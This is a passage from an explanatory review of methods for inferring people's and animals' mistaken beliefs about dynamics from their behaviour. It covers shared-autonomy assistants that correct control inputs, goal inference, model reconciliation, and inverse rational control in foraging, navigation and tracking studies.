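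The experimenter also has to make sure that the person adopts the reward, which is fairly easy when the reward is a game score. One reviewer of the paper by Reddy and colleagues asked how anyone would get a person to optimise a given reward in a real application. The reviewer also doubted that an observer would often want to learn the reward of someone who was badly wrong about the dynamics but willing to demonstrate other tasks first.

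An observer who knows the reward can still miss a person's mistaken beliefs by assuming that the person's beliefs are correct. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings* (2023) uses a known reward and an expert's near-optimal actions to estimate the true dynamics when there are few recorded transitions. A method of this kind would treat the overconfident walker's confidence as evidence that the bridge was safe.

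### Learning the whole planner

Shah and colleagues tested whether an observer who knew the rewards could learn the entire planner without assuming that the person's mistakes came from false beliefs. They simulated 12 types of people on 14-by-14 grids. Some planned perfectly, some looked only a short way ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were overconfident, overestimating the chance that a move would have its most likely result. Half the types also made random errors when choosing moves.

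A neural network learned the planner from 7,000 policies with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner collected when it used the inferred rewards.

| How the observer treats the person | All 12 types | Overconfident, no random error | Overconfident, with random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67% | 88% | 7% |
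| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 80% | 71% | 84% |
| Learns the planner from known rewards first | 90% | 82% | 79% |
| Learns planner and reward together, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86% | 87% | 86% |
| Learns planner and reward together, without that start | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Learning from known rewards gave the best average result, but not the best result for either type of overconfident person. Shah and colleagues suggest that the joint method benefited from starting with a planner that was nearly right. When people planned perfectly, an exact model of the planner achieved 98% of the maximum reward, compared with 87% for the network that learned from known rewards. A flexible model can therefore lose more through approximation than it gains by avoiding a wrong assumption.

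The last row of the table illustrates the theorem. For the overconfident people without random error, this method predicted 73% of actions correctly in new grids, compared with 62% for the method that used known rewards. But the rewards it inferred were almost useless, so predicting someone's actions well is no evidence of understanding what they want.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, leave out the planner. They train a network on behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it learns to predict the reward directly from the behaviour. The network performed almost as well as possible on the test devised by Shah and colleagues. The method relies on people behaving the same way in training and in use. It also does not estimate what they believe, so the walker's family could not use it to predict what the walker would do after learning the true slip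 rate.

### Limits of the 2018 method

Inverse soft Q-learning estimates one fixed set of beliefs about a system's dynamics, so it suits practised users better than people who are still learning how the system responds.

Reddy and colleagues also assume that the observer knows the true dynamics or has learned them separately. The main equations contain only the believed dynamics, but the action-intent prior and an assistant that corrects a person's actions both use the true ones.

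Reddy and colleagues used small models of belief for continuous tasks. They report at most seven parameters, although their appendix lists eight coefficients for the moving point. They expected larger models to need better ways of ruling out implausible beliefs than extra tasks and the action-intent prior. A few parameters may be enough to describe a mistake about inertia or about the speed of a video game such as Lunar Lander, which they used to test the method on people, but would not be enough to describe the monkeys' beliefs about dozens of separate neural units.

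## Correcting a user's control inputs with the recovered model, 2018 onward

Once an observer has estimated how a person thinks a machine responds, a computer can use the estimate to correct the person's commands. Reddy and colleagues call this internal-to-real dynamics transfer. It is a form of shared autonomy, in which a person and a computer control a machine together. Earlier shared-autonomy systems needed either a description of the task or feedback from the user. With this method, the computer needs neither while it assists, but the observer must first use tasks with known rewards to estimate the person's belief.

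The method treats each command as a sign of where the user wants the machine to be a moment later. The computer first predicts the next state that the user expects. It then looks for the action that really leads there, and carries out that action instead of the user's:

executed action = argminₐ D_KL( B(s′ | s, h) ‖ T(s′ | s, a) )

Here h is the user's command, B is the believed dynamics and T is the true dynamics. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ B log(B/T), which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical.

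### A joystick that moves too far

Suppose a person uses a joystick to move a robot's gripper. A full push moves the gripper 10 cm in one step, and smaller pushes move it proportionally less, but the person thinks a full push moves it only 4 cm. When the gripper is 4 cm from a cup, they push the stick all the way and overshoot by 6 cm.

Suppose also that the real and expected movements both vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If the computer carries out a push u, the divergence is (4 − 10u)²/2.

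| Push carried out | Average real movement | Divergence from what the person expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 cm | 18 |
| 0.5 | 5 cm | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 4 cm | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2 cm | 2 |

The computer therefore carries out a push of 0.4 and the gripper reaches the cup, although the computer has no information about the cup.

The correction does harm if the estimated belief is wrong. Someone who knows the real gain will push the stick to 0.4 to move the gripper 4 cm. If the computer calculates that they expect to move it only 1.6 cm, it will reduce the push to 0.16, and the gripper will stop 2.4 cm short. The correction also can't exceed what the machine can do. If the person thought a full push moved the gripper 25 cm, no real command would move it that far.

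Uncertain outcomes cause a different problem, because the formula compares probabilities without weighting them by how much each outcome matters. Suppose the walker from the footbridge example now uses a powered wheelchair with one button for the bridge and one for the road, and the chances of a fall are unchanged. When they press the bridge button, they expect to fall one time in twenty. The real bridge has a divergence of 0.33 from that expectation. The road's divergence is infinite, because a fall that the person thinks possible cannot happen there. The computer therefore takes the bridge, although the road is the better choice for this person. If the road carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fall, its divergence would be 0.15 and the computer would take the road.

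Steering suits the method better because each command has a fairly predictable result. But if both models are fully deterministic, the divergence is infinite for every action that misses the expected state, however narrowly. A working system then has to add spread to the predictions or measure the distance between states instead.

### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues first tried the method on their simulated users. With assistance, the one who ignored inertia tended to go straight to the target. They then recruited nine men and three women, with an average age of 24, to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags without crashing or flying out of bounds. Players had six possible actions, and the nine landing sites served as separate tasks with known rewards.

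Seven settings, including engine power and game speed, govern the game's physics. The researchers could run the game but had no equations for it, so they drew 100 random combinations of settings and used inverse soft Q-learning to estimate how well each one explained people's choices. Game speed mattered far more than the other six settings, so the researchers searched over speed alone and kept the rest at their normal values.

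The best-fitting speed was lower than the real one. A slower game has weaker forces and slower motion, and people had been playing as though they underestimated gravity, so they often hit the ground.

Each player practised for 9 to 18 attempts, then made 45 attempts without assistance and 45 with it. Players succeeded significantly more often with assistance (F(1,11) = 109.58) and crashed significantly less often (F(1,11) = 126.33), with p below 0.0001 for both. Reddy and colleagues plot the success and crash rates but do not give the numbers. Based on the F values, the effect was consistent, as the average change in each rate was about three times its standard deviation across players.

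After each condition, people rated ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I enjoyed playing the game | 3.92 | 5.92 | < 0.001 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 | < 0.0001 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 | < 0.001 |
| I didn't fly out of bounds | 1.67 | 3.08 | < 0.05 |
| I didn't run out of time | 5.17 | 6.17 | > 0.05 |
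| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 | < 0.001 |
| I understood how to complete the task | 6.42 | 6.75 | < 0.05 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 | < 0.01 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 | > 0.05 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 | < 0.01 |

The last two rows fit the idea behind the method. Although the computer was replacing people's commands, they felt much more strongly that it was doing what they intended. They also switched between actions 84 times a minute with assistance and 18 times without it, which helped them keep the craft steady. The assisted players still tended to disagree that they had avoided crashing.

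### Whether better landings show that the belief is right

Reddy and colleagues say the success of the assistance gives them confidence in the belief they recovered, but the assistance might have helped even if that belief was wrong. If the recovered belief is that the game runs slower than it does, the computer will tend to weaken the user's commands, as it did with the joystick. The assisted craft moved 30% more slowly on average, and a slower craft is probably easier to land even for someone who understands the physics perfectly. Comparing the assistance with a version that only slowed the craft by 30% would help separate the two explanations.

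Other assistants have improved landings without estimating anyone's beliefs about dynamics. The same three researchers had already built one in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2018). In a landing test with only four people, it increased successes and reduced crashes. The Lunar Lander assistant in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020) was not given the player's task, yet players who used it succeeded 90% of the time on average. Assistants based on diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic data, also helped. *To the Noise and Back* (2023) reports significantly more successes. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), eight people playing alone landed on target 14% of the time and crashed 86% of the time, and assistance significantly reduced the crashes. Outside that game, *Reinforcement Learning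 for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022) reports that 28 people landed a drone successfully 51.4% of the time alone and 98.2% of the time with help.

Practice is a less likely explanation for the improvement because the assisted attempts did not always come second. The researchers balanced the order of the two conditions, according to the appendix to the 2018 paper. But their test did not include order as a factor, so it could not show whether playing with assistance first changed how people later played alone.

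The balanced order meant that some people needed assistance before they had played unassisted, so the researchers estimated each person's belief from the pooled play of earlier participants. They later fitted a new estimate to that person's own play and confirmed that it was the same. All 12 people may have shared one misconception, but a common limitation, such as slow reactions, could also have produced the same estimate for everyone.

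The better fit of the slower game is more direct evidence for a false belief because it concerns people's choices rather than their landings, but it also has other possible explanations. Inverse soft Q-learning does not account for delayed feedback, unlike the method Golub and colleagues used with monkeys. A player who reacts late may fire the engine at the same moment as one who thinks the craft is falling more slowly. Reddy and colleagues themselves suggest that people may know the real physics but plan with a simplified version because the full calculation is too demanding.

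In *Tool Compensation and User Strategy during Human-Robot Teleoperation*, Carducci and Brown (2024) had 30 people turn a handle to follow a moving target through a rigid rod or through motors, with or without force feedback. People adjusted their movements to suit the device, but less well as the target moved faster. An observer who saw only the fast trials might think people had a wrong model of the device, when the poorer adjustment was partly due to a limit on how quickly they could act.

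### Changing the controls to fit the user

In the joystick example, the correction makes the stick less sensitive, so that a full push moves the gripper 4 cm. A designer could make the same correction by asking the person what each push should do, without inferring anything from their mistakes.

Li, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning User-Preferred Mappings for Intuitive Robot Control*, took this approach with a seven-jointed robot arm and a two-axis joystick. They showed ten people robot movements and asked which joystick input they would use to produce each one. A neural network then learned to convert each person's inputs into the commands the existing controller needed. People answered 7 questions for steering around an obstacle, 10 for pouring, and 30 for picking up a cup and pouring from it.

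These few answers cover only a small part of the robot's range, so the researchers trained the network to follow three assumptions everywhere else. Half a push should move the arm half as far, the opposite push should undo a movement, and the same push should move the arm in similar ways from nearby positions. In simulations, using even one of these assumptions roughly halved the error.

In the human study, people using the full method finished faster on average, took shorter paths and spent less time undoing their own movements than with the original controller or a mapping learned from the answers alone. Some people got stuck with that mapping because no joystick input moved the arm in the direction they wanted.

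The questions reveal how people would like the controls to work, which may differ from how they think the controls work now. Someone can understand an awkward joystick and still want a different one. The answers would therefore be weak evidence of a false belief, though this hardly matters for making a device easier to use. The assumption about undoing movements also fails for a drifting spacecraft, because firing the opposite thruster does not return it to where it was.

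People's expectations can also change abruptly. In *Giving Sense to Inputs*, Rajapakshe, Odobez and Senft (2025) built a robot that follows a taught path while the user nudges it with a joystick. In a pilot study, people correcting movements on a vertical plane that faced sideways expected the same push to have opposite effects depending on whether the plane was on their left or right. A rule that similar positions should have similar controls would tend to smooth out that reversal, so the researchers wrote the reversal into the mapping by hand.

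Twenty people then moved objects between tables in an average of 220 seconds, compared with 259 seconds for the earlier version, and reported a lower workload. All of them placed all three objects, up from an average of 2.55. Some of the gain may have come from smoother paths, which the researchers introduced at the same time. Three wheelchair users also completed the task, though one found it hard to judge the robot's movements from where they sat.

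A learned mapping can also leave the user with too little control. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Point and Go*, compared controls they had designed by hand with a learned mapping that reduces the arm's movements to two dimensions. The mapping was learned from robot movements rather than users' expectations, but it has the same two inputs as the joystick in the study by Li and colleagues. Eleven people took 51.2 seconds to move a banana with the learned mapping and 62.9 with the designed controls, not a significant difference. Opening a cabinet took 183.5 seconds with the learned mapping and 60.4 with the designed controls. People struggled to line the gripper up with the handle and pull the door around its hinge, and the researchers suspect that two dimensions were too few.

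### Inferring the goal and taking over

If a robot can work out that the user wants the cup, it can pick up the cup itself, and the user's mistake about the joystick no longer matters. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) does this with vision-language models, which interpret images and text together. While the user steers, one model lists plausible tasks from the robot's camera images, and another chooses among them using the robot's recent movements. The system runs several copies of this second step and offers help only when enough agree. If the user accepts, the robot completes the chosen task alone.

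Thirteen people used the system for tasks with several steps, such as putting away toys and going through doors. They succeeded 88.9% of the time, compared with 76.4% when they controlled everything themselves. Average completion time fell from 256 to 218.5 seconds. Two older methods of inferring the goal, which relied mainly on how the gripper moved relative to nearby objects, succeeded only 40.3% and 45.0% of the time. In one example, such a method identified the goal as pouring pasta into a box of sweetener because the gripper had moved closer to the box, while the vision-language model chose the pan.

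Common sense can make up for some misleading movements, including those caused by a false belief. A person who overshoots a pan and stops beside a laptop probably still wants to pour the pasta into the pan. But if they overshoot one cup and stop beside another, both goals are plausible, and the system may choose the wrong cup because it can't observe where the user expected the gripper to go. The user can reject the suggestion, but then has to keep steering with the same misunderstanding.

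*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) addresses part of this problem by having the robot move in a way that shows which goal it has inferred, so that the user can adjust their control. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot yet handle tasks that require a precise path or a particular style of motion, such as painting a picture. They also tested it only with able-bodied people.

### Explaining the machine to the user

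The remaining option is to correct the misunderstanding itself. Researchers in automated planning call this model reconciliation. A robot compares its own model with what the person seems to believe, then explains the difference.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. A user can ask why the robot won't pick up a greenish cup. A language model matches the request against the robot's records of known objects, objects currently in view, and actions with their preconditions. The robot might reply that it cannot see the cup, or that it must grasp a bottle before pouring from it. The user can also correct the robot's records, for example by saying that a microwave recorded as closed is open.

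The researchers tested the system on 40 recorded or constructed situations, running each three times. It correctly explained missing objects every time and unmet preconditions 78.8% of the time. Many errors came from obscure names in the robot's records. For example, one cabinet was listed under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes misread as a bag. Adding a dictionary of such terms raised the accuracy to 92.4%. Suggestions for getting a better view of an object were right 78.1% of the time. No one has yet tested whether the explanations help users.

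These explanations cover which objects are present and which actions are possible, but not how far or how fast the arm moves. Explaining a joystick's gain might be less effective, because people adapt to force fields and rotated cursors partly unconsciously. A person told that the gripper moves 10 cm may still need practice before they push the stick correctly.

Feedback can also improve people's performance without making them think they understand more. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025), 150 people taught a virtual robot a puzzle by showing it examples. Each person stated what they meant to teach, and a language model compared this with what the robot had learned. People who received feedback on the match achieved 80.9% of the maximum score, compared with 73.4% for those told only whether the robot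 had learned something and 68.3% for those given no feedback. The difference between the first two groups was only just significant in a one-sided test. People who received feedback on the match were no more likely to say that they had a correct idea of how the robot learned, with an average rating of 2.06 out of 5, compared with 2.24 and 2.28 in the other groups.

### Few recent systems estimate believed dynamics

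Few teleoperation studies from 2025 and 2026 appear to explicitly estimate the operator's believed dynamics. Most infer a goal or redesign the controls. For example, *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) asked people whether the robot did what they expected, but its system uses their intentions.

Work outside teleoperation comes closer. *More Than Irrational* (2025) develops an assistant that tracks a person's changing mental state and cognitive limits while helping them. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a household robot that watches a person and infers what they believe about their surroundings, so that it can tell them about objects they may have missed. In one scenario, the robot's mistakes about the house accounted for more than a third of the error in the inferred beliefs.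 The robot infers beliefs about the current state, so it could notice that someone had missed an object but not that they had misjudged how a joystick controls motion.

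## Inverse rational control of foraging, navigation and reaching, 2018 onward

A monkey searching for food cannot see into a closed box, so it is unsure of the current state. It may also be wrong about the dynamics, or how often food appears in the box. Its beliefs about the dynamics affect its beliefs about the state, because a monkey that expects food to return quickly will soon believe that an empty box is full.

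Earlier work mostly studied beliefs about the current state of the world separately from beliefs about how the world works. The student in Baker and colleagues' animations did not know which food trucks had come but always knew the result of each step. The Lunar Lander players could see the spacecraft but seemed to misjudge its physics. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) set out to estimate both kinds of belief, along with an animal's rewards and costs, from its behaviour.

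### Deciding without seeing the whole state

A partially observable Markov decision process adds observations to the decision process from the footbridge example. The agent never sees the state directly. After taking action a and reaching state s′, it receives an observation o, such as a colour or a sound, with probability O(o | s′, a). It combines what it has observed into a state belief, b(s), which gives a probability to each possible state. Bayes' rule updates this belief after every step:

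b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ B(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts the new state from the old state belief and the believed dynamics, B. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and rescaling makes the probabilities sum to one. Because b contains everything the agent knows about the state, the agent can plan as if b were the state. The Bellman equation still applies, with a value Q(b, a) for each action under each state belief.

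Wu and colleagues used a task with two food boxes. Food appears in an empty box with a fixed probability at each time step and disappears from a full one with another. For the first box, the true probabilities were 0.15 and 0.05, but the simulated animal in their test believed they were 0.20 and 0.10. Opening a box leaves it empty, so the animal's probability of food there drops to zero. Without further evidence, it then changes at each step according to

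b′ = (1 − b) × appearance rate + b × (1 − disappearance rate).

| Steps since the animal opened the box | True probability of food | Probability the animal expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The animal is too hopeful at first and too pessimistic later, although its beliefs about the rates never change. Each box also shows one of five colours, and redder colours are more likely when there is food. If the animal thinks a certain red is five times as likely over a full box as over an empty one, seeing it after two steps raises the animal's estimate of the probability of food from 0.34 to 0.72.

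### Fitting the animal's version of the task

In *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*, an interview by Cashin-Garbutt (2021), Xaq Pitkow defines rational behaviour as "optimal but for the wrong model". Inverse rational control is a method for finding that wrong model. Wu and colleagues assume that the animal knows the structure of the task but may be mistaken about its numerical values. The unknown parameters, θ, include the rates at which the animal thinks food comes and goes, how informative it thinks the colours are, and the penalties it assigns to pressing a button and walking. The reward for food is fixed at 1, so the penalties are in units of food.

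The fit starts with a guess at θ. The algorithm divides the possible state beliefs into bins to keep the calculation manageable. This loses little, since an animal probably cannot tell 70% confidence from 80%. The algorithm then solves the Bellman equation to find the policy an animal would follow if the guess were correct. This policy is soft-optimal, with a temperature that sets how often the animal picks a worse action.

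Next, the algorithm follows the animal's state belief through the recorded session. The experimenter can see the same colours as the animal, so the belief would be easy to calculate if updates were exact. But Wu and colleagues let the belief drift at random between neighbouring bins, so the algorithm calculates how probable each sequence of beliefs is, given the colours and the animal's actions.

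It then scores θ by averaging the following quantity over those sequences:

Σₜ [ log π(aₜ | bₜ; θ) + log P(bₜ₊₁ | bₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁; θ) ]

The first term is high if the animal's actions made sense given its state beliefs, the dynamics it believed in and its costs. The second is high if its state beliefs changed as they would in an animal that believed in those dynamics. The algorithm adjusts θ to raise the score, recalculates the probable beliefs and repeats. This is expectation maximisation, which Golub and colleagues also used with monkeys controlling cursors. Like SERD, it can settle on values that score higher than nearby values but not highest overall.

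### Why many decisions help

At the footbridge, a false belief paired with a matching cost explained the walker's choices as well as the walker's actual belief and cost did. The same trade-off between belief and cost exists in foraging, but foraging animals face more varied decisions.

A simplified animal might press a button to open a box whenever the food it expects is worth more than the effort, ignoring later consequences. If it has the mistaken beliefs in the table and the effort of pressing is 0.30, it waits two steps before reopening a box, because it then expects food with probability 0.34. An animal that knows the true rates but finds pressing a little easier, with an effort of 0.25, also waits two steps, when the probability is 0.27, so a record of these presses would not distinguish the two animals.

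Now suppose that each animal is at the second box and has not opened the first for 20 steps. The cost of walking back is 0.40. The mistaken animal expects 0.67 units of food for a total cost of 0.70, so it stays. The other expects 0.74 units for a total cost of 0.65, so it goes. The rates and costs must fit both kinds of decision, and a wrong combination that fits one may not fit the other. This argument relies on the animal believing in two constant rates. If its beliefs could take any form, some set of beliefs could again explain both choices with the wrong cost.

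Wu and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 time steps from the simulated animal. The fitted parameters were close to the real ones, and the inferred state beliefs correlated strongly with those the animal had held. The fit made food appear too readily and disappear too slowly, which would make an animal open the boxes more often, but it offset this by making the cost of each press too high. A second animal simulated with the fitted values chose each action about as often as the first, spent similar amounts of time in each place, and left similar gaps between presses. A fit can therefore reproduce an animal's habits well while getting its beliefs and costs slightly wrong, because the errors offset each other. Wu and colleagues expected more data to reduce these errors.

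They also suggest using the method to test for superstitions, such as a belief that food in one box makes food in the other more likely. The researcher has to think of the superstition first and include it among the models to be fitted.

### Comparing inferred beliefs with neural activity

If the inferred state beliefs are real, the brain should contain some trace of them. In *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020), Wu, Pitkow and three colleagues proposed a way to look for that trace. Their method treats recorded activity as evidence of what the animal believed when it chose, whereas Golub and colleagues had treated such activity as the command that a monkey issued.

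The researchers first fit a model to the animal's behaviour to infer its probable state belief at each moment. They then analyse neural activity in three steps, which the paper calls encoding, recoding and decoding. In encoding, they look for patterns of neural activity that represent this belief. In recoding, they compare how the represented belief changes over time with how it should change under the fitted model. In decoding, they relate the represented belief to the animal's actions.

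The comparison over time is the hardest part to pass by accident. After the animal opens a box, its expectation of food rises steadily, so a neural signal that only tracked elapsed time would resemble the state belief. But a red cue should make the belief jump, and it would not affect such a signal. In a press release carried by Medical Xpress (2020), Pitkow says researchers can have confidence in the inferred thoughts if their dynamics and those of the brain's representations "run parallel to each other".

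The 2020 study tested the approach on simulated agents and artificial neural data. In a seminar abstract, Pitkow describes training an artificial neural network on a foraging task and analysing the network as though it were a brain. The method recovered the agent's internal model, its reward function and the dynamics of its beliefs within the network's activity. This shows that the method works on a system that performs roughly the computation it assumes. The study could not address whether a monkey's brain does so.

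### Steering to a firefly that has vanished

Dividing beliefs about the state into bins is practical for a task with two boxes but not for an animal moving freely, whose position, speed and uncertainty all vary continuously. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) extended the method to this case in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*.

They used a virtual-reality task from neuroscience known as catching fireflies. A target blinks briefly on the ground, and the subject steers towards the remembered spot with a joystick, earning a reward for stopping close enough. The ground's texture flows past as the subject moves, giving a noisy indication of speed. Each element of the texture soon vanishes, so it cannot serve as a landmark. The subject has to use the visible motion and what they think the joystick does to work out how far they have gone.

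Suppose the firefly is 4 metres straight ahead. The joystick moves the subject at 2 metres per second, but they believe it moves them at 2.5. If they cannot see the ground, they will stop after 1.6 seconds, having gone 3.2 metres. If they can see it and give the visible motion and their expectation equal weight, they will estimate their speed at 2.25 metres per second and stop after about 3.6 metres.

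Someone who believed the speed was 2.25 and ignored the ground would stop in the same place. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could make the ground harder to see. The subject who had been using the ground would then stop nearer 3.2 metres, while the other would still stop at 3.6. Experimenters made such a change for other reasons in *Context-invariant beliefs are supported by dynamic reconfiguration of single unit functional connectivity* (2024), reducing the density of the ground texture 50-fold so that macaques had to rely heavily on what they had learned about the joystick.

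Kwon and colleagues trained a single pair of neural networks by reinforcement learning, because solving this task afresh for every guess at θ would take too long. One network chooses actions, the other estimates their value, and both take θ as an input. They drew a new θ for each training episode, so the networks learned good behaviour for a family of subjects with different beliefs and costs. An extended Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position from noisy measurements, updates each simulated subject's belief about the state.

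The experimenter also can't see what the subject saw, because the subject's nervous system adds its own noise. The algorithm therefore generates 50 possible sequences of noisy observations, works out the state beliefs each would have produced, and averages over them:

Σₜ [ log O(oₜ | sₜ; θ) + log π(aₜ | bₜ; θ) ]

This score is high when the imagined observations are plausible for a subject with parameters θ and the recorded actions make sense given the resulting beliefs. The score does not include the true dynamics, because the experimenter built the virtual world and already knows them.

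Kwon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated subject that made 500 attempts, with 5 to 15 recorded moments in each. The estimates closely matched the subject's true parameters. Accuracy improved roughly with the square root of the number of attempts, so halving the error took about four times as much data. The simulated subject planned the way the method assumes, but real animals may not.

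### Monkeys and people at the joystick

*Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) applies the method to data from real monkeys. The fitted models reproduced the animals' behaviour and showed how the monkeys changed their reliance on what they saw when the joystick behaved unexpectedly. Monkeys also appeared to value targets straight ahead more than targets to the side. The analysis estimated a target's value to the monkey, even though the experimenters had set a reward for reaching it. A monkey that goes less readily to targets at the side might dislike turning or expect to miss.

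Chen, Noel and colleagues (2024) applied the method to 14 autistic and 25 neurotypical people in *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*. The model had separate parameters for moving forward and for turning. They covered how far the person thought a push of the joystick would move or turn them, how variable they thought the result was, how noisy their view of the ground was, how unsure they were at the start, and how much effort it took to move the joystick.

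The autistic participants took more sharply curved paths to the same targets and accelerated faster at the start. The fitted models reproduced the behaviour of both groups. Chen and colleagues conclude that the autistic participants underestimated how fast they were turning and had lower action costs. Someone who thinks they have turned less than they really have will keep turning too long, which could produce a curved path.

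For any one parameter, however, the difference between the groups was small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. The groups separated better when the researchers used the weighted combination of all the parameters that best distinguished them. This improvement would be expected if parameters can partly stand in for one another, as the believed speed and the use of the ground did in the 4-metre example. The belief about how the joystick controls turning had the largest weight, but relying on a combination makes that finding less secure. With about ten parameters and only 39 people, some combination would separate two groups fairly well by chance, and Chen and colleagues report no test on people left out of the analysis.

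### From assumed costs to inferred costs

Researchers studying human movement arrived at a similar method from a different starting point. Izawa and colleagues had chosen a cost function, calculated the best movement and compared it with people's reaches. In *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021) did the reverse, inferring the costs from the reaches.

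A realistic model of reaching should account for how noise varies, since the random error in a movement grows with the strength of the command and uncertainty about a stimulus grows with its size. A person may reach slowly to save effort or because a stronger command would be less accurate, and a researcher using a model with constant noise could mistake the second reason for the first.

The person acts on an estimate of where their hand is, and the experimenter cannot see that estimate. At each moment, the algorithm represents the estimate's possible values with a bell-shaped distribution. It predicts the next movement from that distribution, scores the prediction against the real movement, and revises the distribution based on the result. Noise that depends on the motor command makes the true distribution more complicated, so at each step the algorithm replaces it with a bell curve that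 has the same mean and spread. Schultheis and colleagues recovered the costs in simulations and applied the method to recorded reaches.

Schultheis and colleagues estimated only the costs and the weights on different parts of the task. They took the dynamics as given because movement researchers often have quite accurate models of them. But the person's own model of the arm may not be accurate. The equations use the same dynamics for how the arm moves and for how the person predicts its movement, which is the rational-expectations assumption again. They note that the method could in principle estimate the other quantities too.

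### Tracking a target with mistaken expectations

Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, modeled the person's beliefs about the task's dynamics separately from the actual dynamics. In their task, a person uses a mouse to follow a target that wanders randomly across a screen. Researchers use the task to measure how well people can see faint targets because it takes far less time than asking for hundreds of separate judgements. However, earlier analyses had found much more perceptual uncertainty than traditional tests did.

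A mistaken belief can cause this discrepancy. Suppose the target's random steps have a standard deviation of 2 pixels. One person knows this and sees the target's position with a typical error of 12 pixels. Another thinks the standard deviation is 1 pixel and sees the position with a typical error of 6. For both people, the best estimate, given by a Kalman filter, moves about 15% of the way from the expected position to the observed one, so they lag behind the target by the same amount. A researcher who assumes that both know the true step size will infer an error of 12 pixels for each, which is twice the second person's actual error.

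The second person's estimates jitter less, which could reveal the difference, but random hand movements add jitter too. A person who dislikes moving the mouse will also lag. Straub and Rothkopf therefore compared four models, each including the one before it.

| Model | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Ideal observer | Uncertainty about where the target is |
| Optimal actor | Uncertainty about the cursor and random errors in movement |
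| Bounded actor | A cost for moving |
| Subjective actor | The person's own beliefs about how the target moves |

In the last model, the person can be wrong about the size of the target's random steps. They can also believe that the target has a gradually changing velocity, although it has none. A person with this belief expects the target to keep going after a few steps in one direction, so they overshoot and have to come back. Both beliefs are about how the world changes on its own, whereas a drone pilot's mistake is about the effect of their own commands.

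Straub and Rothkopf applied their framework to three published data sets. They compared models by estimating how well each would predict new data, to avoid favoring a model just because it was flexible. They found overwhelming evidence that their model explained the data better than models of perception alone. That comparison combines the effects of movement errors, costs and mistaken beliefs. Isolating the effect of beliefs requires comparing the subjective actor with the bounded actor, which is identical except that its beliefs about how the target moves are correct.

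Traditional tests of eyesight provide an outside check on the paper's estimates of perceptual uncertainty. The paper originally reported that, at the five higher levels of contrast, the subjective actor's estimates were on average 1.20 times those from a traditional test, compared with 1.73 times for the ideal observer. Straub and Rothkopf (2024) explain in *Correction* that their code multiplied by √2 where it should have divided. The correct ratios are 2.39 and 3.46 at those levels, and 4.40 and 5.87 at the lowest contrast.

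The subjective actor still comes closer to the traditional test, and Straub and Rothkopf say that their conclusions are qualitatively unchanged. But the original figure suggested that the subjective actor had almost closed the gap, while in the corrected figure more than half of the gap remains. Either tracking a moving target involves more uncertainty than judging a still one, or the model is missing something else that people do. If the model is missing something, its estimates of beliefs and costs may partly reflect what it is missing.

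*Study protocol TransTAM* (2024) describes plans to use the tracking method in research on emotional disorders, estimating people's movement variability, costs and beliefs about the target from a few minutes of data. Earlier studies had found that physical effort feels more costly to people with major depression. A patient who follows the target slowly might have a higher cost of effort or might expect the target to move less, and the method's value to a clinician depends on distinguishing these explanations.

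In *Computational elements of natural vision*, Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025) argue for extending such methods to everyday behaviour. People crossing rough ground look about 1.5 seconds ahead and choose paths that are flatter over at least the next five steps. They accept a longer route to avoid changes in height, and how much longer depends on their leg length. Rothkopf and Hayhoe take this as evidence that walkers have good internal models of their own bodies. They recommend estimating those models formally with laboratory tasks that preserve the structure of natural behaviour but let the experimenter control the uncertainties. On a mountain path, for example, the researcher would not know how clearly the walker saw each rock.

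### Telling objectives apart when the dynamics are known

Fixing the believed dynamics makes it easier to study what a person is trying to do. Sadeghi, Sharif Razavian and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, asked 18 people to keep an unstable cursor on a screen for six seconds by moving one hand from side to side. They compared the results with earlier recordings from two monkeys. The cursor's velocity was

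ẋ = λ(x + p),

where x is the cursor's position, p is the hand's position, and λ sets the difficulty. If the hand does not respond, the cursor runs away from the centre ever faster.

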